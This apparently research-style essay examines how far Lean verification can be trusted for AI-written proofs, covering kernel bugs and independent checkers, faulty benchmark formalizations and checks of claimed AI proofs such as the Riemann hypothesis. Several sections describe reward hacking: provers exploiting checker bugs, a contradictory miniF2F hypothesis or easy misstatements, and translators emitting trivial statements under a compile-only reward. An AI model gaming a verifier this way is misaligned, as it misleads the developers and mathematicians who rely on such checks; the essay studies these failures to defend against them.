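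The developers also made changes that did not address a known exploit. The kernel now rechecks the induction rules it generates, and rejects numbers that take up more than 128 MB unless the user raises the limit. Lean now requires a recent version of GMP, a library for arithmetic with very large numbers, because bugs in older versions could in rare cases make Lean give wrong results. The official Linux releases had used one of those older versions.

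### Did a second kernel help?

These bugs put to the test Paulson's doubt that independent checkers catch errors that a kernel misses. This is how nanoda did on the false proofs from July and August:

| Fault in Lean's kernel or runtime | Did nanoda accept the false proof? |
|---|---|
| Unchecked argument in a nested type | Only an outdated version did, through a different bug |
| Equality test that depended on earlier questions | No |
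| Wrong answer about what is a proposition | Yes |
| Overflowing memory counter | No |

Nanoda also caught all the mistakes that Selsam had found in the first search, so a second kernel does catch errors that the first one misses. Paulson could reply that people found these bugs by looking for them, not by noticing that two kernels disagreed about someone's proof. But when a proof comes from an untrusted model, what matters is that nanoda would have rejected most of the exploits.

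The proposition bug is the worrying exception, because the official kernel and nanoda both had it, so one mistake was enough to get past both. Separate programs can share a mistake when their authors follow the same design or find the same case confusing. The risk is greater when one program borrows from the other. Mario Carneiro based his kernel, lean4lean, directly on the official one, and it is "not really an independent implementation", according to Reservoir's *Lean-for-Lean* page. It had the Collatz bug too, but Lean's developers believe it does not have the proposition bug. Up-to-date copies of nanoda and lean4lean would therefore probably have stopped all four exploits between them, though neither would have done so alone.

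### Con-leche and con-ron

Lean's developers responded partly by encouraging more checkers. The Lean Kernel Arena, a public site that tests them against one another, had 36 by December 2026. Even many checkers could share a mistake, so Breitner wanted one with a proof that it never accepts a false theorem.

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes how he got there. On 30 July he asked Claude to modify nanoda so that it would justify every step in set theory. Each Lean expression would stand for a set. If the checker simplified one expression to another, it had to prove that both stood for the same set. If it gave an expression a type, it had to prove that the expression's set was a member of the type's set. This would have shown that each accepted proof was sound, but nothing about the checker in general. The modified checker could handle a sizeable part of Mathlib, but the extra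 work made it too slow, so Breitner abandoned it.

One part of the experiment, the tool `lean-inductive-models`, turned out to be useful by itself. It rebuilds Lean's inductive types from five basic ones and proves their rules as ordinary theorems, so nobody has to take those rules on trust. This is close to the "honest toil" that Paulson had recommended two weeks before Breitner announced the tool. The tool also caught both exploits of the equality bug.

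Breitner's next checker, con-leche, comes with a proof that **every environment it accepts has a model in set theory**. An environment is the whole collection of definitions and theorems that the checker receives. The model follows the one Carneiro built for Lean's type theory, in which types are sets and proofs are members of those sets. Claude wrote both the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision, as de Moura reports in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026).

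It follows that con-leche cannot accept a proof of `False`. The model interprets `False` as the empty set, and a proof of `False` would have to be a member of that set. The theorem rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz "disproof", including ones nobody has thought of yet. In the four-link chain, the theorem connects "accepted" directly to "true in the model".

The guarantee depends on three assumptions:

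- The set theory used for the model is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, a Lean proof of Lean's consistency needs some assumption of this sort.
- The official Lean kernel was right to accept con-leche's own proof. This sounds circular, given that kernel's record, but a bug in the official kernel matters here only if it affected this particular proof. Other kernels can recheck the proof as well.
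- The compiler and runtime turn con-leche's Lean code into a program that does what the code specifies. The theorem is about the code, but a computer runs the compiled program.

The last assumption is a weakness. The overflowing counter was a fault in the runtime, and so was the bug in a text-cutting function that Trail of Bits used for its own "proof" of Fermat's last theorem. The company came across that bug while trying out GPT-5.6 for code review.

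To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into another programming language, Rust. He then used Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust code in Lean, to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. Lean and Rust have different compilers and runtimes, so the same low-level bug is very unlikely to affect both programs, and checking a proof with both protects well against such bugs.

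Con-leche's theorem does not guarantee that the checker accepts every valid proof. A program that rejected everything would also satisfy the theorem. Sozeau and colleagues proved a stronger result for their Coq checker, that it accepts everything its formal specification allows and nothing else, although it leaves out some of Coq's features. In practice, con-leche accepts all of Mathlib. It takes about 100 seconds with eight threads and executes about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel.

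Carneiro has been working for years on a similar proof for lean4lean, which would be valuable because lean4lean follows the official kernel closely. At the time of the Collatz bug, his proof did not yet cover inductive types, and de Moura thinks Carneiro would have found the bug when he reached that part. By December there were rumours that AI had completed the remaining theory, but nobody had published it.

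Lean 4.35.0, released in October, made this kind of checking easy by adding the command `lake check`, which exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox with a stripped-down version of the official kernel. `lake check --paranoid` also runs four other kernels (nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron) and a copy of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption. In November, Sutherland used three of those four kernels in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and all three accepted the proof. De Moura warns that the present method does not scale to the largest projects, one of which has more than 50 million lines.

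### Would a model in training exploit a kernel bug?

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean for mathematicians, recommends further tests for AI-written code. It rejects two opposite reactions to AI-written proofs. Some people think any result with Lean code must be correct, while others think kernel bugs and reward hacking together make Lean's approval nearly worthless.

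Soon after the DeepSeek exploit, GasStationManager (2025) pointed out in *A more robust RL pipeline?* that nobody would be notified if a model broke the checker during training. Jason Rute replied that good tools could reduce the code people need to trust to a small, heavily inspected core. He expected few problems after that, unless a model did something as ingenious as finding a bug in the kernel itself. Models were finding such bugs a year later, in 2026.

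So far, though, they have done so only when someone asked. Breitner wrote in December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless its user had explicitly told it to, only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. Hulin and Selsam were also deliberately looking for bugs. Their results show that models have the ability, but not that a model would use it when asked for an honest proof.

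Breitner is in a good position to notice such a case, but his observation has limits. AI companies do not publish most of the proofs their models write in training. A false proof of a true theorem is also easy to miss, because a true result raises no suspicion. And the LongCat team's model shows that a prover can learn to cheat without anyone asking it to, if cheating earns a reward.

A kernel bug is much harder to find by chance than the tricks that model used. DeepSeek's exploit needed only two ordinary pieces of Lean in the same proof, while Brossard's proof of 0 = 1 needed a metaprogram, a malformed type and two carefully chosen expressions that the kernel would treat as the same. An attempt with only some of these pieces gets no reward, so training doesn't reinforce partial progress. A small prover that learns mostly by trial and error is therefore unlikely ever to produce the complete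 exploit.

This is less reassuring for a strong general-purpose model, which can read the kernel's source code, reason about it and test its ideas before submitting anything. It may also have read public reports of earlier bugs. De Moura's warning that AI will keep finding bugs applies most to models like this.

GasStationManager proposed detecting checker faults during training by including some statements known to be false, or by pairing a statement with its negation. If the model "proves" a false statement, or both a statement and its negation, the checker must be faulty. Rute thought obviously false statements might not work, because a model may not try to prove them, so the false ones would have to look plausible. GasStationManager also warned that if developers discard every model caught this way, they may end up with one that exploits the checker only on statements that are not part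 of the test.

GasStationManager also suggested having a second model read each proof without using Lean. In a small trial, OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 both noticed the unfinished `apply?` step in DeepSeek's false proof. But both also rejected a valid proof because they could not follow its dense string of tactics. A model that makes such mistakes could flag proofs for closer inspection, but would be a poor source of rewards.

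Developers can also keep metaprograms out of the submitted files, since the July bugs could be reached only through them. De Moura is right that the kernel's soundness should not depend on such a rule, but most competition proofs do not need metaprograms, so adding the rule as an extra safeguard in training has little downside. The rule would not be enough alone, because a filter has to recognize every way a Lean file can run code.

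The best current defence is probably to recheck rewarded proofs with con-leche and at least one kernel that does not run on Lean's runtime, such as con-ron or nanoda. If rechecking every proof is impractical, developers can check a random sample, plus every proof of a theorem the model had previously failed to prove. A disagreement between kernels would expose an exploit even when the theorem is true, which planting false statements as a trap cannot do.

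## How often do the formal statements used in training misstate the problem?

Strict checking can show that a model proved exactly the statement it received, but not that the statement expresses what people meant. Most training statements come from autoformalization, and people read very few of them. Benchmarks get more scrutiny, yet manual audits have found mistakes in about a third of one standard set and about 40% of another.

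A misformalized statement can be false, in which case no valid proof can earn the reward. It can also be true but much easier than the intended problem, in which case the reward is given for proving the wrong statement.

### Kinds of mistake

Some statements have contradictory assumptions. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes an early version of a problem in the combinatorics benchmark CombiBench, about an endlessly repeating sequence of letters whose shortest period is N. The Lean version assumed that no number smaller than N is a period. But 0 is smaller than N, and every sequence trivially repeats after 0 steps, so no sequence meets the assumption and any conclusion can be proved from it.

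Other formal statements leave out a condition. Another CombiBench problem is to prove that, for 997 points in the plane, the midpoints of all the pairs include at least 1,991 different points. The first Lean version did not require the 997 points to be different. If they are all in the same place, there is only one midpoint, so the Lean statement was false.

The quantifiers in a statement ("for every" and "there is") can also be wrong. Rute (2025) started a discussion, *ProverBench*, of a benchmark that DeepSeek had released with its prover. One problem in the benchmark is to prove that infinitely many pairs of positive whole numbers p and q satisfy |α − p/q| < 1/q². Niels Voss noticed that the Lean version requires a pair for each positive n but doesn't require the pairs to differ. If α is positive, a solver can round it up to get p, set q = 1, and give the same pair every time.

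Voss also found a statement with an undeclared variable z. By default, Lean lets such a variable stand for anything. A claim that 4kxy − 1 never divides certain sums therefore became a claim that it never divides any positive whole number, which is false because 4kxy − 1 divides itself.

Lean's arithmetic conventions cause many other mistakes. Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and its functions must return a value for every input, even where ordinary mathematics leaves the result undefined. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and dividing by zero gives 0.

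One problem in FormalMATH, a benchmark of 5,560 statements, is misstated because its Lean version includes n = 0. The original assumes that for every positive n, the sum of a_d over the divisors d of n is 2ⁿ. Lean treats 0 as having no divisors, so at n = 0 the sum is 0 while 2⁰ is 1, and the assumption implies 0 = 1.

Another FormalMATH problem compares the numbers of the form a² + 1 with those of the form b² − 4b + 5, for positive integers a and b. The second set should be 1, 2, 5, 10 and so on, which contains the whole first set. But when subtraction stops at zero, b = 1, 2 and 3 all give 5, so the second set loses 1 and 2. It is then contained in the first set instead, which makes the formal claim false.

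Lean's handling of division by zero can make a problem harder. One miniF2F problem asks for the solution of 2 + 1/(1 + 1/(2 + 2/(3 + x))) = 144/53. On paper, x cannot be −3, −4 or −11/3, because each makes a denominator zero. In Lean, the left side still has a value at these points, so a proof has to rule out the three cases separately.

### Fermat and Goldbach

Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician behind the Xena blog, gives an example of a faulty definition. With the names and symbols changed, it is:

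```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ n x y z : ℕ, 2 < n → x ^ n + y ^ n ≠ z ^ n
```

Fermat's last theorem says that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But the Lean statement uses ℕ, the type of natural numbers, which includes 0. Setting x, y and z to 0 and n to 3 gives 0 + 0 = 0, so the Lean statement is false. The definition still compiles because Lean does not require a statement to be true, but no proof of the statement can compile. In training, a prover would get a reward of 0 for every honest attempt. AlphaProof, which also tries to disprove its training statements, could disprove this one with a single counterexample.

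A mistake that makes a statement easier is more dangerous, because the proof does compile. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built such a statement on purpose in December 2026. Goldbach's conjecture implies that every even number n from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes. In simplified form, the misleading version is:

```
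theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h : Even n) (h6 : 6 ≤ n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ 2 ∧ q ≠ 2 ∧
      p + q - n = 0
```

With ordinary subtraction, the last line would mean that p + q equals n. In Lean it means only that p + q is at most n, so the primes 3 and 3 work every time. For n = 20, Lean calculates 3 + 3 − 20 = 0.

The service Comparator Live accepted the proof with all six of its kernel checks, and it was right to, because the theorem is true as written. Karazoupis then checked whether 3 + 3 equals n for 999,998 even numbers, and it did only for n = 6. A deliberate trick doesn't show how often such mistakes happen by accident, but it does show that more kernels don't help here, because they all check the same statement.

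### How DeepSeek-Prover-V2 used a contradiction

A model has also earned a pass from an accidental mistake. The miniF2F problem `mathd_algebra_275` gives the value of the fourth root of 11 raised to the power 3x − 3, and asks for its value when raised to the power 6x + 2. One widely used version was:

```
theorem mathd_algebra_275 (x : ℝ)
    (h : ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (3 * x - 3) = 1 / 5) :
    ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (6 * x + 2) = 121 / 25
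```

1. The fourth root of 11 is 11 to the power 1/4. But Lean treats this 1/4 as a division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 0.
2. 11⁰ is 1, and 1 to any power is still 1.
3. The assumption h therefore becomes 1 = 1/5, which is false.
4. Anything follows from a false assumption, including the required answer.

Thomas Zhu noticed that DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had used the tactic `exfalso`, which replaces the goal with `False`, and then relied on the contradiction, so it never had to work with powers of 11. Kimina-Prover, a rival model, did not solve the problem. Zhu thought DeepSeek's model might have learned during reinforcement learning to recognize and exploit such mistakes.

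That is plausible, but one proof is weak evidence for it. One call to Lean's numerical simplification tactic exposes the contradiction, so a prover could easily come across it by trying standard tactics. `exfalso` is also a normal part of legitimate proofs by contradiction.

Unlike the `apply?` exploit, this proof is valid, and comparator would accept it. A human mathematician who noticed the contradiction would probably tell whoever set the problem. A prover gets the full reward for using the contradiction, and reporting it would not increase that reward.

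### What audits have found

In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) manually compared every formal statement in miniF2F with the problem in ordinary language. *Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) reports a similar inspection of ProofNet. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers and counted a fault as certified only if a machine could confirm it.

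| Benchmark | Statements | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 488 | By hand | About 40% had an error |
| ProofNet, Lean 4 versions | 371 | By hand | 118 (31.8%) had an error |
| FormalMATH | 5,560 | Automatic | 141 certified faults |
| ProverBench | 325 | Automatic | 208 certified faults, mostly added axioms |
| CombiBench | 100 | Automatic | 1 certified fault |

The automatic counts are not error rates, because one statement can have several faults and the checkers miss most errors of meaning. On a Lean 4 version of ProofNet, the checkers certified only 5 faults, although the manual inspection had found mistakes in 118 entries.

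ProverBench also has a serious problem with axioms. One file leaves a linear function T unspecified and adds the axiom that T(1, 0) = 3. The axiom therefore applies to every linear function, including the one that always returns 0, so it implies that 0 = 3 and makes every theorem in the file provable. In the discussion that Rute started, Alex Meiburg estimated that a third of the benchmark used axioms.

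Most of the errors in miniF2F made problems easier. Ospanov and colleagues classed 88 statements as simplified, 81 as excessively simplified, and only 16 as unprovable. One Olympiad problem, for example, requires proving an inequality and finding when its two sides are equal, but the Lean version left out the second part.

These rates depend partly on how strict the auditors are. Ospanov and colleagues removed three assumptions from an equation problem because the English version did not state that the denominators were nonzero. Joseph Myers, who formalizes Olympiad problems, adds such assumptions because ordinary mathematics takes them for granted. Auditors can also be wrong. Ammanamanchi and colleagues object that a ProofNet theorem about vector spaces omits the condition that the space is finite-dimensional, which they call essential. But the theorem also holds in infinite dimensions,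 given the axiom of choice, so the Lean version is true and more general than the textbook's.

Nobody can review a large training set this closely, but the validation half of miniF2F, which developers often use for training, has been reviewed. Of its 244 statements, 84 were simplified to some degree and 3 were unprovable.

For other training sets, the translating model's error rate gives a rough estimate of how many statements are faulty. Ospanov and colleagues had Lean experts judge translations of the miniF2F test problems, with one attempt per problem. The Kimina team's translator was right 88% of the time and another, Herald, 55%. On corrected versions of the problems, the figures fell to 80% and 52%, perhaps because both models had seen the originals in training. Some of the failures were statements that did not compile, which a training pipeline would discard. It is therefore reasonable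 to assume that 10% of a good translator's statements are faulty, though that figure may be too low for a poor one.

### From faulty statements to rewarded proofs

The share of faulty statements can be much larger among rewarded proofs than in the training set. Suppose 100 of 1,000 training statements are faulty. A prover succeeds on 80% of the faulty statements, because they are easy or contradictory, and on 20% of the 900 sound ones. With one attempt at each, it receives 80 rewards for faulty statements and 180 for sound ones, so 80/260, or about 31%, of the rewarded proofs are proofs of faulty statements.

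In general, if a fraction f of the statements is faulty and the prover's success rates are p on faulty statements and s on sound ones, the share is

fp / (fp + (1 − f)s).

Expert iteration trains the model to imitate every accepted proof, so 31% of the new examples would be proofs of the wrong theorem. Group-relative training gives a success less weight when more of the attempts in its group pass. If eight of ten attempts at a faulty statement pass, each gets an advantage of +0.5, for a total of 4. If two of ten attempts at a sound statement pass, each gets +2, again totaling 4. The faulty statements therefore supply only 10% of the total positive advantage, the same as their share of the training set.

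Choosing problems of medium difficulty further reduces the share of faulty statements. Ji and colleagues kept statements that their model proved one to four times in eight attempts. With the assumed success rates, this rule would keep about 82% of the sound statements and 6% of the faulty ones, and fewer than 1% of the remaining statements would be faulty.

This protection works only when the model already finds the faulty statements easy. If the model spots a contradiction in just 20% of its attempts, the problem looks hard and the filter keeps it. Each proof that uses the contradiction then gets the same large advantage as a genuine proof of a hard theorem. These statements are the most likely to teach a model to look for contradictions.

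The gap between 80% and 20% is larger than the one measured on miniF2F. With 32 attempts per problem, the small DeepSeek-Prover-V2 model proved 136 (80%) of the 169 statements that Ospanov and colleagues had classed as simplified, and 104 (62%) after they repaired them. Simplified statements made up 35% of the benchmark and about 36% of everything the model solved, so they were only slightly overrepresented among its solutions. But the model could already solve about three quarters of miniF2F. On harder problems, where it usually fails, a misstatement that makes the problem easy would have a bigger effect.

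Ospanov and colleagues also tested a complete pipeline, from English problem to Lean proof. With Kimina's translator and a version of Goedel-Prover-V2, 77.5% of the original test problems ended in an accepted proof. The figure fell to 49.2% when excessively simplified versions got no credit, so more than a third of the accepted proofs were for such versions. With corrected problem statements, the share was only about 6%. Experts had screened the translations in both cases, so much of the original loss seems to come from English statements that someone had simplified before translation.

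Hubert and colleagues argue that a wrong translation can still be useful for training AlphaProof, because it is still a definite piece of mathematics to practise on. This is a good argument for statements that are wrong but still difficult, but it is much weaker for contradictory ones, because a prover can only practise finding the contradiction.

### Rewarding a translator for compiling

Developers can also use reinforcement learning to train the translator, and then the choice of reward matters a great deal. The easiest reward is a pass whenever the translation compiles. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, tested this on about 1,000 problems from miniF2F and ProofNet. They compared it with a reward that also required another model to judge the translation faithful to the original. These were the results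 at the end of training:

| Model and reward | Compiled but judged unfaithful | Compiled and judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, compiling only | 85.1% | 13.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, compiling and faithfulness | 7.2% | 34.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B, compiling only | 83.2% | 10.4% |
| Gemma-4-12B, compiling and faithfulness | 3.7% | 23.2% |

With the simpler reward, nearly all of Qwen's translations compiled, but few stated the right problem. A translator can always earn this reward with a theorem that states only `True`. Gemma also got worse during training, as the share of its translations that were both compilable and faithful fell from 16.5% to 10.4%.

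The large gap between the two rewards is convincing, but the exact figures for the second reward call for some caution. The judge that scored those translations also supplied part of their reward, so the models may have learned to write translations that pass the judge but that a human expert would reject.

This is more serious than an occasional mistranslation. A translator trained only to produce statements that compile would keep giving the prover trivial theorems, and the kernel would correctly accept the proofs.

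### Which remedies work?

The most reliable way to test for a false statement is to try to prove its negation, because if Lean accepts the proof, nobody has to trust a model's opinion. This test would remove Buzzard's version of Fermat's last theorem at once, but not `mathd_algebra_275`, whose assumptions contradict each other. A statement with contradictory assumptions is true, so a sound system can't disprove it. Developers can test such statements by keeping the assumptions, replacing the conclusion with `False`, and asking the prover for a proof.

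Rute recalls that the first DeepSeek-Prover paper described tests for both false and contradictory statements, and was surprised that the company had not cleaned up ProverBench in the same way. But neither test detects a true statement that is too easy, like the misleading Goldbach theorem. In miniF2F, simplified statements outnumbered unprovable ones by about ten to one, so these tests would miss most of the errors.

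A model can look for such errors by comparing the two versions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tried this on 92 labeled problems, asking about six types of error for each. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it reported were real. Such a filter might still be useful in training, where discarding a good statement does little harm if there are millions more. GPT-5.2 did poorly on what they call formalization errors, such as a mistranslated goal, where the statement is complete but means something else.

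Back-translation is a variation on this. One model translates the Lean statement back into English without seeing the original, and another compares the two English versions. Ospanov and colleagues tested this on Herald's translations, with up to 128 attempts per problem. The automated judge passed 97.5% of the test problems, while Lean experts passed only 62.7%. These figures are not quite comparable, because the experts checked only the first translation that compiled, while the judge could apparently check the others too. With a single attempt, the judge was stricter than the experts, passing 59% of the Kimina translator's work where they passed 88%.

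Repeated attempts are a likely reason for this reversal. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 3% of bad translations. If a translator gets 128 independent tries at a problem it can't translate, there is a 98% chance that the judge accepts at least one bad version. A pipeline that retries until the judge accepts a translation therefore selects for the judge's mistakes.

The pipeline in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* includes such retries. If none of the first translations passes both the compiler and the model that checks their meaning, the translator uses the feedback to revise its best attempt until a version passes both. This probably recovers many good statements, but those that needed the most revision also deserve the most suspicion.

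Some changes to Lean's settings take almost no effort. Zhu recommends turning off the feature that accepts undeclared variables, as do Ammanamanchi and colleagues. Zhu also suggests disabling division of natural numbers, which would probably have stopped `mathd_algebra_275` from compiling.

Human review is still the best way to check whether a formal statement matches the original problem, but it is slow and imperfect. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found eight certified faults in each of the two corrected versions of miniF2F that Ospanov and colleagues had released. At one minute per statement, one person would need about 670 working years to read AlphaProof's 80 million training statements.

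People can, though, estimate the error rate to within about five percentage points by reviewing a random sample of 400 statements. A second sample should come from the proofs that earned a reward, since faulty statements can be more common there. Reviewers could start with proofs that derive `False` from the problem's assumptions and very short proofs of problems that are supposed to be hard.

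## When is a proved statement the result people wanted?

One bad statement among millions does little harm to a training run. But when someone announces a solution to a famous problem, everything depends on one statement, and people can afford to check it closely. In November 2026 Kevin Buzzard used his Xena post to set out four questions about any Lean proof, particularly one written by an AI:

1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem as people state it?
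2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement and not some other one?
4. Is the proof valid, or does it rely on a bug in Lean's kernel?

Comparator and the independent kernels deal with the last two. The second can be hard to check because AI-written proofs can be enormous. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's last theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He said he couldn't comment on the proof until he had seen it compile, so Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 GB of memory.

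The last step is to check whether the true statement is the intended result. This takes a reader who knows both Lean and the mathematics, and the amount they must read varies enormously from one theorem to another.

### Lean code that proves something else

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Buzzard counted 290 theorems with Lean code and reports that for around 38 of them (13%) the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960. Its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard considers impressive in itself.

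OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete. Still, a reader who sees that a paper's Lean code passes every check could easily assume that Lean had checked the main result. The software gives no warning, because the code does prove the theorem it states. For Lech's conjecture, the theorem in the challenge file for comparator is the corollary, so a pass would confirm only the corollary.

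Timothy Chow anticipated this problem in December 2025, in the discussion *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems* (Rute, 2025). He distinguished a Lean proof of a well-known conjecture from a Lean proof of a lemma or theorem in a new preprint. The second is much harder to assess, because an ordinary referee would struggle to tell whether the Lean theorem is the same as the one in the text, even if the author is honest and helpful. He suggested setting that problem aside for now. Less than a year later, OpenAI's release contained hundreds of such cases.

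Lean code seems to make a result more reliable. Three of OpenAI's papers have been withdrawn over a sign error, and none of them came with Lean code. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) observed that several AI results without Lean certificates had needed retraction, but no results with them had. This is a good record, although nobody had yet put many of the Lean proofs in OpenAI's release through all four of Buzzard's tests, and Buzzard had no reason to expect any to fail.

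### Definitions that nobody has checked

Axiom Math's proof of the classification of finite simple groups raises a different difficulty. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are of whole numbers. The theorem classifies them all into several infinite families and 26 exceptions called sporadic groups.

The Lean theorem takes a few lines, but its file imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. Only about 5,600 of those lines affect the theorem's meaning. They define the groups on the list, including most of the sporadic groups, which Mathlib doesn't have yet. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic definitions carefully.

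He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is the intended one is that Axiom's system proved it. If the library had defined the Monster, the largest sporadic group, incorrectly, the real Monster would probably be missing from the list, so the theorem would be false and have no proof.

This reasoning doesn't work for a definition that covers too much. If one of the infinite families accidentally included every large simple group, the theorem would be true and far easier to prove. The same would happen if the definition of "simple" left some simple groups out. These two kinds of mistake are therefore the most important to look for when reading the 5,600 lines.

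An unproved conjecture lacks even this support. Buzzard describes a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. One way to test the definitions behind such a statement is to prove basic facts about them, because a wrong definition will usually lack some property that mathematicians know the real object has. In the discussion that Rute started, Joseph Myers explained that a definition might need such facts to justify its correctness before it could be added to Mathlib.

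### A loophole in an Erdős problem

Short statements can fail to capture the intended result too. Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems in the twentieth century, many of which can be stated in a sentence or two. AI's greatest successes in mathematics as of August 2026 were on these problems, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

Problem 123 on the main website for these problems starts with three whole numbers a, b and c, each at least 1, no two of which share a factor greater than 1. It asks whether every large whole number is a sum of distinct numbers of the form aᵏbˡcᵐ, none of which divides another. As written, the problem allows a, b and c all to be 1. In that case 1 is the only number of the required form, so no whole number above 1 is such a sum. This one-line proof shows that the answer to the problem as written is "no".

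Erdős can't have meant the problem exactly as posted, which has a one-line disproof. Star Fleet, an AI system built by Snyder, proved in Lean that the answer is "yes" when a, b and c are all greater than 1. This version is named `IntendedStatement` in the Lean file. A reward for settling the problem exactly as posted would have been just as high for the one-line disproof.

The risk is greater when a solver may either prove or disprove a statement, because an error that makes the statement too weak or too strong can then make an open problem trivial. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) presents a benchmark of 68 open problems that AI systems must prove or disprove in Lean. With $300 to spend on each problem, GPT-6 Astra solved 3% and four other systems solved none. These low scores are some evidence that the benchmark's statements have few easy loopholes, since five strong systems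 would probably have found them.

### The Riemann hypothesis

All four questions had good answers for the proof that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with Claude and released on 20 November 2026. He published about 17 million lines of Lean code without a paper.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. Mathlib already contained a definition of this conjecture. Written in a slightly different but equivalent form, it is:

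```
def RH : Prop :=
  ∀ s : ℂ, riemannZeta s = 0 →
    (∀ k : ℕ, s ≠ -2 * (k + 1)) → s ≠ 1 →
      s.re = 1 / 2
```

The Riemann hypothesis can be stated formally as follows: every complex number s has real part 1/2 if the zeta function is zero at s, s is not a negative even integer, and s is not 1.

Two of Lean's conventions that make other statements mean the wrong thing cause no problem here. The definition explicitly excludes 1, where the zeta function is undefined in ordinary mathematics. Lean also treats 1/2 as a real number, because `s.re` is a real number.

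People also had plenty of time to check the definition. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, reported it more than a year before the proof, along with a Lean proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions. Mathlib also has proofs that the zeta function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and of the equation that relates its values at s and 1 − s. A wrong definition would be very unlikely to pass all these tests. Nobody had shaped the statement to fit a particular proof, and in December 2025 Elliot Glazer already thought that people had scrutinized it thoroughly.

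### One day of checking

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof, going through Buzzard's questions in order:

1. The statement is Mathlib's own, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted.
2. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Community members wrote a file that states the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Comparator and a similar feature of con-leche both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
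4. Lean's kernel, con-leche, con-ron and several other checkers accepted the exported proof.

Sutherland also confirmed that the 8,322 Mathlib files used in the proof were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, which rules out a quiet change to the definition of the zeta function. The exported proof is about 62 GB. Con-leche checked it in just over three minutes on 64 threads, and nanoda took about 28 minutes on 80. At first, the versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean could not check the proof because they did not support one of its inductive types, but a newer version of con-leche supported it.

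*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that some of the slowest runs were still going on the morning of 22 November. Lean's own kernel had accepted every module in a replay but had not finished checking the exported copy.

In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports a separate check he ran at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 modules compiled, the main theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted everything. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of only about 76,000 lines that proves the same theorems. Rubinstein ran comparator on it with six kernels, and all six accepted it after five hours. He could not use comparator's sandbox on his computers, but Sutherland's sandboxed runs gave the same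 result.

Maier also mentions a check that tests both the statement and the proof. Volunteers combined Alpöge's theorem with an existing formalization to derive Robin's inequality, which is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The inequality states that for every n above 5,040, the sum of n's divisors is less than e^γ · n · log log n, where γ is about 0.577. Someone who doubts Mathlib's definition of the zeta function can read this statement instead, because it involves only divisors, logarithms and a constant.

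A result's name can still suggest more than the theorem covers. Alpöge also proved what he calls the generalized Riemann hypothesis, but his Lean theorems cover only Dirichlet L-functions, a family closely related to the zeta function. Mathematicians often use the same name for an unproved conjecture about much broader families.

### Navier–Stokes: three different questions

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) pointed out that the Riemann proof had no written version, so nobody could check the Lean proof against one. OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, announced on 8 September 2026, had both a long paper and a Lean proof. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the flow of fluids such as water, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down in a finite time.

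Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that the Lean proof does not show that the paper's argument is correct. They do not mean that the result is in doubt.

**Is the Lean theorem proved?** Yes. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct.

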